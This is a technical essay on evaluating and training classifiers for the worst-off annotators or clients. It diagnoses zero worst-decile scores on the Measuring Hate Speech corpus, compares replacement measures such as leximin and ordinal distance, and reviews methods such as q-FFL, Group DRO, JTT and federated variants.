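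The drop on disputed posts is hard to interpret, because the average opinion of 106 workers can differ from the majority among the three who labeled a post. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues got a better result with 18 annotators. Measured against the majority label, a majority vote of the heads reached an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for the ordinary classifier. The combined answer cannot exceed the one-answer ceiling in either case.

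The individual predictions are still useful for spotting disputes. In the experiment with 18 annotators, the variance of the heads' votes, which can range from 0 to 0.25, averaged 0.049 when their majority vote was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. A forum could send the posts on which the heads disagree to human moderators, although a moderator who makes one decision for everyone has the same maximum score.

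## Diagnosing a score of zero and choosing a replacement

A worst-off score is degenerate if every classifier gets the same value, because it then can't help anyone choose between them. The most common such value is zero. Disagreement between people can cause a score of zero, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer may never match some of them. Having very few test labels per person can also cause it, because a single mistake can then give someone a zero. The remedies differ, so an evaluator should find the cause before picking another score.

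### The zeros in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus

The clearest example is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the third dataset that van der Meer and colleagues used. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, which 11,143 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled. Each worker answered ten questions about every comment they saw, most on a five-point scale. Van der Meer and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the rating for each of three questions, which ask how far a comment dehumanises a group, how disrespectful it is and whether it supports genocide.

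Worst-decile F1 is 0.0 for every method on all three questions. In a passage that focuses on the dehumanisation question, the paper attributes the zeros to high disagreement and states that the worst-off tenth of annotators "always disagree" with the classifier's most likely rating. The full results for the other two questions are in the appendix.

| Question | Agreement, as the study classes it | Per-annotator F1, annotator selection | Per-annotator F1, all data | Worst-decile F1 |
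|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | low | 31.3–32.8 | 20.2 | 0.0 |
| Respect | medium | 45.6–46.6 | 25.9 | 0.0 |
| Genocide | high | 69.8–71.2 | 70.0 | 0.0 |

The table leaves out conventional active learning because the appendix repeats that method's dehumanisation values in the per-annotator columns for the other two questions, presumably by mistake.

The zeros persist even on the question with the most agreement, where the average annotator's F1 is about 70. This is a reason to doubt that disagreement alone causes them, since one would then expect them to disappear on that question. It doesn't refute the explanation, because if a tenth of the annotators always scored zero, the others would only need to average 78 for the overall average to be 70.

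Agreement about genocide is also high only compared with the other two questions. Sachdeva and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found values below 0.5 for all ten questions. Alpha can be low even when most ratings match, because chance alone produces a lot of agreement if nearly everyone gives nearly every comment the lowest rating.

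### What a shortage of test labels would produce

A person's macro-F1 is zero only if the classifier gets all of their test labels wrong, so the chance of a zero depends on how many test labels they have. According to the paper's dataset overview, the experiments used 57,980 labels from 7,807 annotators, or an average of 7.4 each. With a tenth of the comments in the test set, the average annotator has only 0.74 test labels.

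The following calculation shows how many zeros to expect from a classifier that is equally accurate for everyone:

1. Suppose the number of test labels per person follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, with mean λ = 0.74. A share e^(−λ), or 48%, of the annotators then have no test labels and get no score.
2. Of the annotators who do get a score, 67% have one test label, 25% have two and 8% have three or more.
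3. If the classifier has accuracy p and its errors are independent, it gets all n of a person's labels wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 70% accuracy this is 30% for people with one label and 9% for people with two.
4. Averaging over everyone with a score gives

share of zeros = (e^(−λp) − e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ)),

which is 23% at 70% accuracy. The worst tenth scores exactly zero whenever this share is at least 10%, which here means at any accuracy below about 86%.

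With exactly one test label per person, the limit would be 90%, the same as for the worst tenth of single items.

The study used less than half of the labels that are publicly available. UC Berkeley's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* lists 135,556 labels from 7,912 annotators. Using all of them would have helped, but not enough:

| | Data in the study | Full public release |
|---|---|---|
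| Labels | 57,980 | 135,556 |
| Annotators | 7,807 | 7,912 |
| Average test labels per annotator | 0.74 | 1.71 |
| Annotators with at least one test label | 52% | 82% |
| Share of these with a score of zero at 70% accuracy | 23% | 15% |
| Accuracy below which the worst tenth scores zero | 86% | 78% |

To apply the calculation to the three questions, we need the classifiers' accuracy, which the paper doesn't report. Per-annotator F1 is a good estimate when people have so few labels. For a person with one test label, F1 is either 0 or 1, the same as accuracy. For a person with two labels, one of them predicted correctly, macro-F1 is always 1/3, while accuracy is 1/2. Average F1 is therefore a little lower than accuracy. This assumes that each person's macro-F1 is averaged over only the ratings that appear in their labels or predictions. If it were averaged over all five, nobody with a single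 test label could score above 0.2, and an average of 70 would be impossible.

| Question | Per-annotator F1, annotator selection | Approximate accuracy | Predicted share of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation | 32 | 35% | 56% |
| Respect | 46 | 50% | 41% |
| Genocide | 70 | 73% | 20% |

All three shares are well above 10%, so by this calculation the worst-decile F1 would be zero on every question even if the classifier served everyone equally well.

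About 4,100 annotators have a score, so the lowest tenth is about 410 people. On the genocide question, about 820 would have a score of zero. The lowest tenth would therefore mean little in this case, because the scores don't determine which half of those 820 people is worse off.

The conventional scores, macro-F1 against the majority label, are mostly only 26 to 28 for genocide, and a classifier that always predicted the same rating could reach at most 20. The classifiers therefore probably predicted the most common rating nearly all the time. If so, most of the zeros belong to people who gave a different rating to the only comment on which the study tested them.

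### How far to trust the calculation

The calculation assumes that everyone has the same accuracy and that errors are independent. The share of zeros rises if accuracy differs between people or if one person's errors tend to occur together. Uneven workloads can lower it, because labels are then concentrated in people who have several. The column for the full release gives some idea of this effect, since its annotators have more than twice as many labels and the predicted share is still 15%.

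Independence is harder to defend for the full release. Sachdeva and colleagues included 70 reference comments, and every worker rated six of them, so each comment has several hundred labels. If one of these comments is in the test set and the classifier gets it wrong, that single error could produce hundreds of zeros.

There is also good evidence that some annotators really do differ from others in a consistent way. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, modelled the ratings in this corpus with a method from educational testing. For two neighbouring ratings k − 1 and k, their model is

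log(probability of k / probability of k − 1) = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − annotator's severity − difficulty of step k.

An annotator with high severity needs a more hateful comment before giving a higher rating. The model estimated these differences between annotators with a reliability of 94%, so they are not just noise. On a five-point scale, someone who always rates one step away from the usual rating would never match the classifier exactly, even though they rank the comments in the same order as everyone else.

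Disagreement and sparse labels can also produce zeros together. Disagreement lowers the accuracy of a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, and sparse labels then turn that lower accuracy into zeros. This probably happened on the dehumanisation question. For genocide, I think sparse labels are the better explanation, because they would produce the zero even if no annotator persistently disagreed with the classifier.

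### Checks that would separate the causes

The easiest check needs no new training. For the genocide question, the evaluator groups the annotators by number of test labels and compares the share of zeros in each group. About 310 people should have three or more test labels in each split. If zeros come from chance, about 2% of these people, or five or six, should score zero. If a tenth of all annotators always disagree with the classifier, at least 31 of these people should score zero.

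This check doesn't work for dehumanisation. At 35% accuracy, 27% of people with three labels would score zero by chance alone, so the evaluator needs many more labels per person. Kennedy and colleagues gave each worker only 26 comments in total, so a single test split can't provide enough. The evaluator can get more by using cross-validation and pooling each person's results from all the splits. The table shows how quickly zeros from chance would then disappear.

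| Test labels per person | Zeros from chance at 73% accuracy | Zeros from chance at 35% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 65% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% |
| 7, about the average in the study's data | 0.01% | 5% |
| 17, about the average in the full release | practically none | 0.07% |

With the full release, a worst-decile score that stayed at zero would therefore be strong evidence of persistent disagreement.

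Another option is to group annotators by severity, which the public dataset lists for each annotator, and score each group. In the study's data, ten groups of equal size would have about 580 test labels each. If the strictest or most lenient group had an accuracy close to zero, severity would be a large part of the problem. The evaluator should estimate severity from the training labels only, since the published estimates also use the test labels. This check would miss people who disagree for other reasons, because their severity may be average.

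### Degenerate scores other than zero

A score can also get stuck at values other than zero. On the loyalty question in the MFTC, a corpus of tweets labelled for moral content, worst-decile F1 is 22.2 for nine of the ten active-learning methods that van der Meer and colleagues tested, and 21.7 for the tenth. These results are in the second of two blocks that the appendix labels "betrayal". Conventional F1 for the same nine methods ranges from 62.4 to 71.5, so the classifiers differ.

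The lowest tenth of the 23 MFTC annotators is two people, and the worst-off score of 22.2% is two ninths. Three splits average two ninths if the lowest two people score 1/3 in two splits and zero in the third. An annotator with two test labels, one of them predicted correctly, has a macro-F1 of 1/3, so the whole score may depend on a handful of labels. This is a guess from the arithmetic, but listing the lowest scorers' test labels would settle it. Annotators have about 56 test labels on average, but the lowest scorers could still have only a few.

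Training on all the data gives a higher worst-decile F1 of 26.1, so not every method ties on this score. But it also gives the lowest per-annotator F1, 51.2 compared with 54.1 to 57.3 for the others. If the worst-decile score depends on two people with hardly any labels, it is weak evidence that the method is better for the worst-off.

#### A perfect score for a constant prediction

In federated learning, a client can get a perfect score from a classifier that has learned nothing. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (Naseer, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) simulated federations of ten clients to find which pretrained language models help the worst-off client most. In the most uneven split tested, the smallest client had about 20 training examples, and many clients held texts from only one class.

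Suppose a client's texts are all about sport. A classifier that labels every text "sport" has perfect precision and recall on that client's test data, so its macro-F1 is 1.0. Naseer and colleagues call this version of the score client-local macro-F1. Because a client with one class can rank at the top for this trivial reason, the score hides the clients that a worst-off score should find.

Their repair, client-class macro-F1, still averages over only the classes that the client holds, but computes F1 on the test data of the whole federation. The constant classifier now mislabels every text about another subject as sport. With C equally common classes, its precision falls to 1/C while its recall stays at 1, which gives

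F1 = 2 / (C + 1).

That is 0.40 for four classes and 0.33 for five. For two classes it is still 0.67, above the 0.64 that the worst client reached with the baseline classifier on the two-class dataset, so the repair is much less effective for binary tasks.

The choice of score changed one of the study's results. Naseer and colleagues tested Ditto, a method that trains a personal model for each client while pulling it towards the shared one. They measured how much of the gap between training alone and training together Ditto closed for the worst client. On three datasets, it closed 12%, 5% and 4% of the gap when measured with client-class macro-F1, and 0%, −22% and 23% when measured with client-local macro-F1.

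Client-local macro-F1 measures performance on data like the client's own, while client-class macro-F1 measures performance on a wider mix of inputs. Naseer and colleagues argue that a deployed client needs the client-class score. That seems right if the client's future data will be more varied than its past data, but not if the client is a clinic that will only ever see one kind of case. The replacement also doesn't work when each annotator's own labels are treated as the truth for that annotator, because nobody knows how they would have labelled the texts they didn't see.

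A zero can still be informative if only some classifiers get it. When Naseer and colleagues divided the same amount of data among 50 clients, the worst client's score with a small conventional classifier was zero in two of five runs. With RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, it was between 0.79 and 0.84 in all five. The score was useful there because it showed that the small classifier failed a client that RoBERTa served well.

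#### Ties on the hardest query

Search engines have the same problem with their hardest queries. Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, studied TREC, a series of competitions in which research teams submit their search systems' results for a shared set of queries. In the 2021 competition on finding relevant passages, 83% of the submissions tied when Diaz scored each one by its worst query. Diaz gives two reasons why most systems have a minimum of zero. Each system may fail on a different query, or all of them may do poorly on the same query. In the first case, the tied systems still differ in which queries they fail on.

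### Comparing replacements on one small dataset

A small example shows how the possible replacements differ. Ten annotators rate the same four comments from 0 (not hateful) to 4 (very hateful). Classifier A predicts the ratings 0, 0, 4, 4. Classifier B predicts 0, 1, 3, 4, and classifier C predicts 1, 1, 3, 3.

| Annotators | Their ratings | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Accuracy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
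| Six | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Three | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| One | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The lowest tenth is one person, so worst-decile accuracy is zero for all three classifiers. The replacements do separate them, but they don't agree on which is best:

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Worst-decile accuracy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
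| Rank by leximin | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Accuracy for the worst half | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| The same, as a share of the ceiling | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Worst-decile ordinal distance (lower is better) | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| People with accuracy below 40% | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| People with accuracy below 60% | 40% | 100% | 70% |

#### Leximin

Leximin compares the lowest scores of two classifiers and, if they tie, moves on to the second-lowest, then the third-lowest, until it finds a difference. B wins in the example because its second-lowest score is 50%, while A and C have zeros there. A beats C because A has four zeros and C has seven. This applies the idea behind lexicographically fair learning to evaluation.

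Diaz recommends leximin over the plain minimum for two reasons. Leximin always ranks a system higher if one person's score improves and nobody else's falls, whereas the minimum changes only when the lowest score does. Leximin also rarely produces ties. The table shows how many systems tied with at least one other when Diaz measured each ranking's quality by average precision, which is higher when relevant results are nearer the top.

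| Dataset | Systems | Tied on the minimum | Tied on the lowest quarter | Tied on leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2004, difficult queries | 110 | 54 | 2 | 2 |
| TREC 2021, passages | 63 | 51 | 2 | 0 |
| TREC 2023, half-remembered items | 30 | 30 | 26 | 2 |
| MovieLens, film recommendations | 21 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| BeerAdvocate, beer recommendations | 21 | 21 | 21 | 0 |

Breaking ties is useful only if the differences are real. Leximin can choose between two classifiers based on one person's score, and it ranks them without measuring how much they differ. Diaz notes that leximin isn't a statistical measure by definition, and suggests a smoothed version that compares averages of k neighbouring scores in the sorted list. Setting k to 1 gives ordinary leximin, and setting it to the number of people gives the plain average.

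Leximin would not have helped with the hate speech results. Diaz points out that it ranks classifiers exactly as the average does when scores can take only two values. Two thirds of the annotators with a score have one test label, so their score must be 0 or 1. Leximin would first compare the number of zeros, which is about 820 for genocide, with a standard deviation of about 26 from chance alone. A classifier with ten fewer zeros would rank higher, even though such a difference could easily be noise.

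#### A wider tail, or the whole curve

Averaging over more people than the lowest tenth also breaks ties, and it gives a number. In the example, the mean of the lowest fifth is enough to put B ahead, at 25% compared with zero for the other two. It works for the same reason as choosing models by their three worst groups.

The width of the tail is hard to choose. The tail has to include more people than have a score of zero, or its average will be zero too. By the calculation above, that means more than 20% of annotators for genocide and more than 56% for dehumanisation, but an average over 60% of people is a poor measure of the worst-off. Diaz's table shows the same limit, since all 21 systems still tied on BeerAdvocate when scored on the lowest quarter.

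Plotting the mean score of the lowest-scoring share α of people, for every α from a few per cent to 100%, avoids having to choose a single α. The left end of the curve shows the worst-off and the right end is the average over everyone. In the example, B is better than A until α reaches 70%, where both average 43%, and A is better beyond that. A reader can then see how much weight on the worst-off it takes to prefer B. The curve leaves zero at the share of people for whom the classifier got nothing right.

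#### Ordinal distance

When ratings are ordered, an evaluator can measure how far off a prediction is. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* does this for sarcasm and paraphrases by dividing the distance between the prediction and the rating by the length of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, a prediction that is one step off counts as a 25% error rather than a complete failure. For a worst-off score, the evaluator should average these errors for each person, not each item, and then take the tenth of people with the highest averages.

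For soft labels, the LeWiDi competition used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. If the annotator gave a single rating, this distance is the average distance to that rating, weighted by the predicted probabilities. If someone rated a comment 2, a prediction split evenly between 1 and 3 has an error of 25%, and one split evenly between 0 and 4 has an error of 50%. JS is 1 in both cases, because neither prediction puts any probability on 2.

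C has the best worst-decile distance in the example because its ratings are never more than one step from any annotator's. But it never gives six of the ten annotators the rating they chose. Ordinal distance favors this kind of compromise, which is reasonable if a slightly wrong rating does little harm, but not if a platform removes every comment rated 4 and keeps every comment rated 3.

The result also depends heavily on the annotator who rated everything 2 and may just have clicked the middle of the scale. Without that person, the highest error would be 12.5% for B and 25% for A and C, so B would rank first.

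Merging ratings is a simpler way to avoid penalising near misses. Sachdeva and colleagues reduced the dehumanisation and genocide scales from five levels to two, and agreement between annotators rose on both. They chose the merged levels to improve the fit of their statistical model. An evaluator should likewise have a reason for merging that doesn't depend on the scores, because choosing levels after seeing the results makes it easy to favour one classifier.

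#### Score relative to the ceiling

The attainable ceiling shows whether a better classifier could have avoided the zero. In the example, the three groups of annotators never give the same rating, so the lowest accuracy can't exceed 1/3. With four comments and one fixed answer for each, the highest possible minimum is 25%, which the predictions 0, 1, 2, 4 achieve. So all three classifiers could have done better for the lowest-scoring person.

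Dividing by the ceiling doesn't break the tie, because zero divided by 25% is still zero, but it becomes useful with a wider tail. The highest possible accuracy for the worst half is 40%, so B does as well as any classifier that gives everyone the same answer, while A reaches half of the ceiling.

In sparse data, even the best possible classifier may score zero. An evaluator can test for this by using the most common rating of each test comment as the prediction. If these predictions are wrong on every comment rated by an annotator, for more than a tenth of annotators, real classifiers will almost certainly score zero too, because they must predict without access to the test labels.

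#### Share of people below a threshold

The share of people whose score falls below an acceptable level is probably the easiest replacement to explain. Readers can understand "One in ten users gets the right answer less than 40% of the time" without knowing any statistics. This measure can also still be informative when some people score zero.

However, the ranking depends on the threshold: B is the best of the three classifiers at 40% and the worst at 60%. The evaluator should therefore choose the threshold before seeing the results, based on what users need. A share also doesn't reflect how far below the threshold people are, so it wouldn't change if their scores rose from zero to 35%.

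Shares can also tie, because they only count people. Diaz tested a similar score, the share of queries with at least one relevant result among the first ten. On the 2004 TREC data, 95 of the 110 systems tied with at least one other.

When each person has few labels, chance puts many people below any threshold, so the share below it needs to be compared with a no-inequality baseline, just as the worst-decile mean does.

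#### Soft scores

Switching from F1 to JS also removes the zeros. On the dehumanisation question, worst-decile JS ranges from 0.478 for the best annotator-selection method to 0.547 for training on all the data, so it separates the methods. But it tends to favour vague predictions, as the previous section explained, and it is as vulnerable as F1 to selection noise when people have one test label each.

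### Which replacement to use

The right replacement depends on why the score is zero. If people have enough labels and disagree, I would report the whole curve with the ceiling, since together they show how many people the classifier fails and how much of that it could avoid. If the labels are ordered, ordinal distance is a good addition, but the report should still include accuracy so that readers can spot a classifier that only predicts compromise labels.

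If the score is zero because there are too few labels, none of the replacements helps much. They will give different classifiers different scores, but those scores mostly reflect average error and chance. The evaluator needs to pool more test labels per person or score larger groups of people. If neither is possible, it is better to report that the data can't support a worst-off score for individuals.

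An evaluator who gets a zero, or any value that hardly changes between classifiers, can go through these steps:

1. Score a trivial classifier that always predicts the most common label. If it gets the same worst-off score as the real ones, the score is probably degenerate. If some real classifiers score zero and others don't, the zero may be a genuine finding.
2. Count the test labels of each person in the lowest tenth, not just the average over everyone.
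3. Calculate the share of zeros that chance alone would produce. If it is above 10%, a worst-decile score of zero is no evidence of unequal service.
4. Pool each person's test labels through cross-validation and score again, looking separately at the people with the most labels. Zeros that remain point to persistent disagreement.
5. Compute the ceiling. If it is also zero, or close to it, no classifier that gives everyone the same answer can do much better.
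6. For ordered labels, check how far off the wrong predictions are. If most are off by one step, exact matching is too strict.
7. Look for people or clients with only one class in their test data, whose scores may be perfect for a trivial reason.

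## Training a classifier to raise the score

Developers can also train a classifier for the worst-off directly. Standard training minimises the average loss, so people whose data are rare or unusual have little influence on the result. The main alternatives give more weight to people with a high loss, and differ mostly in how much more.

### From the average to the worst client

In federated learning, let F_k be the average loss of client k and p_k its share of the training data. The standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), minimises the sum of p_k × F_k over all clients. Agnostic federated learning (AFL), the method of Mohri and colleagues, allows any mixture of clients and minimises the loss on the worst one:

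minimise over classifiers { the maximum over λ of Σ λ_k F_k },

where the weights λ_k are at least zero and sum to 1. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the client with the highest loss, so AFL is the maximin rule applied to training.

q-FFL, the method of Li and colleagues, covers the range between the two. It minimises

Σ p_k × F_k^(q+1) / (q + 1).

With q = 0 the formula is the ordinary average, and as q grows it approaches AFL. In the formula's derivative, client k's gradient, which gives the direction that changes its loss fastest, has the weight p_k × F_k^q.

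Here is one training step with q = 1 for the ten users from the first example, treating their error rates as losses. (Real training needs a smooth loss such as cross-entropy.)

1. The losses are 0.05 for five users, 0.10 for three, 0.40 for the ninth and 0.60 for the tenth. Each user has p = 0.1.
2. Multiplying p by the loss gives 0.005, 0.010, 0.040 and 0.060.
3. Dividing by the total over all ten users, 0.155, turns these numbers into shares. The tenth user gets 38.7% of the weight instead of 10%.
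4. The server averages the users' gradients with these weights and moves the classifier a small step in the direction that lowers the weighted loss.
5. It then recalculates the losses. If the tenth user's loss has fallen to 0.30 and the others are unchanged, that user's share drops to 24%.

The same ten users would get these weights under other objectives:

| Objective | Each user at 5% | Each user at 10% | Ninth user | Tenth user |
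|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (q = 0) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| PropFair, M = 1 | 8.2% | 8.7% | 13.1% | 19.6% |
| q-FFL, q = 1 | 3.2% | 6.5% | 25.8% | 38.7% |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| q-FFL, q = 5 | almost 0% | 0.01% | 11.6% | 88.3% |
| AFL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

*Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues, 2022) introduces PropFair, which gives each client the weight p_k / (M − F_k), where M is a constant larger than the losses. PropFair aims for a classifier where no change would bring a relative gain on average. The CVaR row uses the same measure as before, the average loss of the worst fifth, as a training objective.

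AFL is the hardest of these to optimise. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) notes that worst-group accuracy has no gradient at the point where one group replaces another as the worst. The training signal can therefore jump from one group to another. Li and colleagues found that AFL needed more rounds than q-FFL to reach similar performance and suspected this was the reason.

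### What q-FFL achieved in 2019

Li and colleagues compared q-FFL with ordinary averaging on four datasets. Each cell shows the result for q = 0, then for the chosen q.

| Dataset | q | Average accuracy | Worst 10% of devices | Best 10% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3% → 87.7% | 43.0% → 69.9% | 95.7% → 94.0% |
| Synthetic data | 1 | 80.8% → 79.0% | 18.8% → 31.1% | 100% → 100% |
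| Tweets | 1 | 65.1% → 66.5% | 15.9% → 23.0% | 100% → 100% |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1% → 52.1% | 39.7% → 42.1% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

On Vehicle, the worst tenth gained 27 points and the average didn't fall. The gain on Shakespeare is smaller than the variation between runs. The chosen values of q range from 0.001 to 5, so a developer has to try several on each new dataset.

q-FFL even beat AFL at AFL's own goal. On a clothing dataset with three classes, accuracy on shirts, the worst class, was 66.0% with ordinary training, 71.4% with AFL and 74.7% with q-FFL. The other two classes paid for this, with pullovers falling from 84.5% to 77.9% and T-shirts from 85.9% to 78.7%.

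### Worst groups, with and without group labels

Group DRO is the counterpart of AFL for groups such as demographic categories, and requires a group label for every training example. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses it for patients who had different combinations of medical tests. The frequency of each combination may change with clinical practice, so training targets the worst mixture of combinations instead of the mixture in the training data.

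Group DRO shifts its weights gradually. After each step it multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η sets the speed, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.2 and 0.8. With η = 0.1, the ratio of the second group's weight to the first's grows by about 6% per step, and after 50 steps the second group has 95% of the total weight.

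CVaR-DRO does without group labels. It usually works on single examples, and at each step it trains on the share α with the highest losses. Liu and colleagues developed Just Train Twice (JTT) for the same situation:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, but stop early, before it has learned every training example.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new classifier on all the data, with several copies of each example from step 2.

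They tested the methods on four datasets where a misleading cue predicts the label. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so ordinary classifiers often misclassify waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the classifier predicts hair colour and the cue is gender. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | CivilComments (toxicity) |
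|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) | 67.9% (82.4%) | 57.4% (92.6%) |
| CVaR-DRO | 75.9% (96.0%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 60.5% (92.5%) |
| JTT | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| Group DRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

JTT closes about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. CVaR-DRO does much worse, apparently because the examples it picks keep changing. On Waterbirds, the group on which ordinary training does worst makes up about 1% of the training data and 19% of JTT's list of errors, but only 1% to 10% of the examples CVaR-DRO picks. When Liu and colleagues updated JTT's list every 10 epochs (passes through the data) instead of every 50, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.6% to 77.1%.

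JTT still needs group labels in the validation data. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. A small validation set may be enough, since 119 labelled images gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% on Waterbirds.

These methods protect groups of examples, so to raise a worst-decile mean over annotators, a developer would have to apply the same formulas to each annotator's average loss.

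### Federated methods in 2026

Recent federated methods try to avoid steps that raise any client's loss, instead of choosing weights for the clients. Suppose client A has 90% of the data, which favors moving the classifier in the direction (1, 0), while client B has 10%, which favors (−0.6, 0.8). The weighted average is (0.84, 0.08). Its inner product with B's direction is −0.44, which is negative, so the step tends to raise B's loss. Adding 0.44 times B's direction gives (0.576, 0.432), the closest step that avoids this, and it still tends to lower A's loss.

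*CRAFT* (Wang, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) applies this kind of correction separately to each layer of a neural network. It starts from the previous round's step and requires the corrected step to have a positive inner product with every participating client's update. *FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) starts from the FedAvg step and changes it only if some client would make too little progress. Its server also stores the updates of clients that took part in the previous ten rounds.

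#### A gain of 221.5%

Wang and colleagues report that CRAFT raised accuracy for the worst tenth of clients by 221.5% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Accuracy rose from 14.9% with FedLF, the next-best method, to 47.9% with CRAFT. A gain of 33 points is large, but the percentage is high mostly because 14.9% is so low. The same result would be a gain of about 3,100% over FedAvg, which scored 1.5%, and an undefined percentage gain over AFL, which scored zero.

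On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, CRAFT raised the worst tenth's accuracy from 40.8% to 47.4%, a gain of 6.6 points, or 16.2% in relative terms. The worst-served clients end up with almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the gain there is five times as large in points and almost 14 times as large in relative terms. Papers should therefore report the absolute scores before and after the gain.

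The baseline's low score also depends on the experiment. Irshaid and colleagues tested both methods on equally uneven CIFAR-10 data, but with 100 clients instead of 1,000 and a different network, and the order of the two methods reversed. With 5% of clients taking part in each round, the worst tenth scored 54.2% under FedLF and 52.0% under CRAFT. With 10% taking part, the scores were 61.2% and 58.7%.

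Noise probably lowers all the worst-tenth scores in the CRAFT experiment. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, or about ten per client if 1,000 clients share them. If a classifier were 80.6% accurate for every client, which is CRAFT's average accuracy, the worst-scoring tenth would still average only about 56% on ten images each.

#### FedPCD and the failure of AFL

Irshaid and colleagues compared FedPCD with ten other methods on three image datasets, at three levels of data unevenness and two participation rates. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with the most uneven data and 5% of clients taking part in each round.

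| Method | Average accuracy | Worst 10% of clients |
|---|---|---|
| AFL | 26.8% | 7.2% |
| FedAvg | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| q-FFL | 50.6% | 24.0% |
| CRAFT | 65.1% | 32.0% |
| FedLF | 65.6% | 38.6% |
| FedPCD | 71.9% | 52.9% |

The single worst client over five runs had an accuracy of 41.0% with FedPCD and 0.0% with AFL. AFL's worst tenth scored lower than FedAvg's in all 12 settings on CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, although AFL is designed to protect the worst-off clients. It did beat FedAvg on a clothing dataset when the data were very uneven. AFL's low average on CIFAR-10 suggests it failed to train properly, perhaps because with 5% participation the server can only look for the worst client among five.

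On CIFAR-100, AFL had the most even accuracies of any method, but only because its accuracy was low for everyone, a form of levelling down. q-FFL did little better than FedAvg in most CIFAR-10 settings, so its success on Vehicle doesn't carry over reliably to harder tasks.

A method can score higher for the worst-off tenth but lower on average. On the clothing dataset, with the most uneven data and 10% participation, FedLF scored 65.7% for the worst tenth and 87.0% on average, while FedPCD scored 63.2% and 87.9%. FedLF is the better choice in that setting for a developer who cares most about the worst-off.

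Irshaid and colleagues report that FedPCD did best for the worst tenth in 17 of 18 settings. For each setting, they used the best of six values of FedPCD's main parameter, but they tuned the rival methods only once per dataset. With the parameter fixed at 0.02, the value used for the paper's figures, FedPCD still leads in 15 of 18 settings. On CIFAR-100 with the most uneven data, however, the worst tenth scored below 8% under every method.

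### Language models and reward models

Group DRO has also been used to train language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts maths problems into groups and gives more training weight to the hard ones. In a small test on MATH, a set of competition problems, the share of problems in the worst group that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. A simpler version of Group DRO reached 37.7% and concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while the better version used about 24.

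Training for worst-off users is harder when the users want different things. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. MaxMin-RLHF instead trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group scores lowest. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested this method on film reviews, where the majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred short ones. The method served the minority roughly as well as the majority only when the minority's share reached about 20%.

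The reason is a lack of data. The error bound for a group's reward model shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of labels from that group. A group with 5% of the labels therefore has a bound about 4.5 times as wide as one based on everyone's labels, and training may optimize for preferences the group doesn't have. Mukherjee and colleagues instead use everyone's labels to learn a shared set of features, and each group's labels only to learn how to combine them. They report improvements of up to 20% in win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's.

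*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for individual users. Its reward model combines a few shared functions with personal weights learned from a handful of the user's choices. Training puts more emphasis on users whose preferences are still hard to predict after this adjustment. The method measures that difficulty on choices it didn't use for the adjustment, so it is less likely to reward memorising.

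### Overfitting to small groups

A large neural network can often memorise all its training examples. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so weighting the groups differently changes very little. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that Group DRO can therefore produce a classifier nearly as biased as ordinary training does. The inventors of Group DRO addressed this with early stopping and strong weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), to keep the network from memorising the small groups. JTT's sensitivity to its settings has a similar explanation, because choosing them by average accuracy typically led to longer training and weaker penalties.

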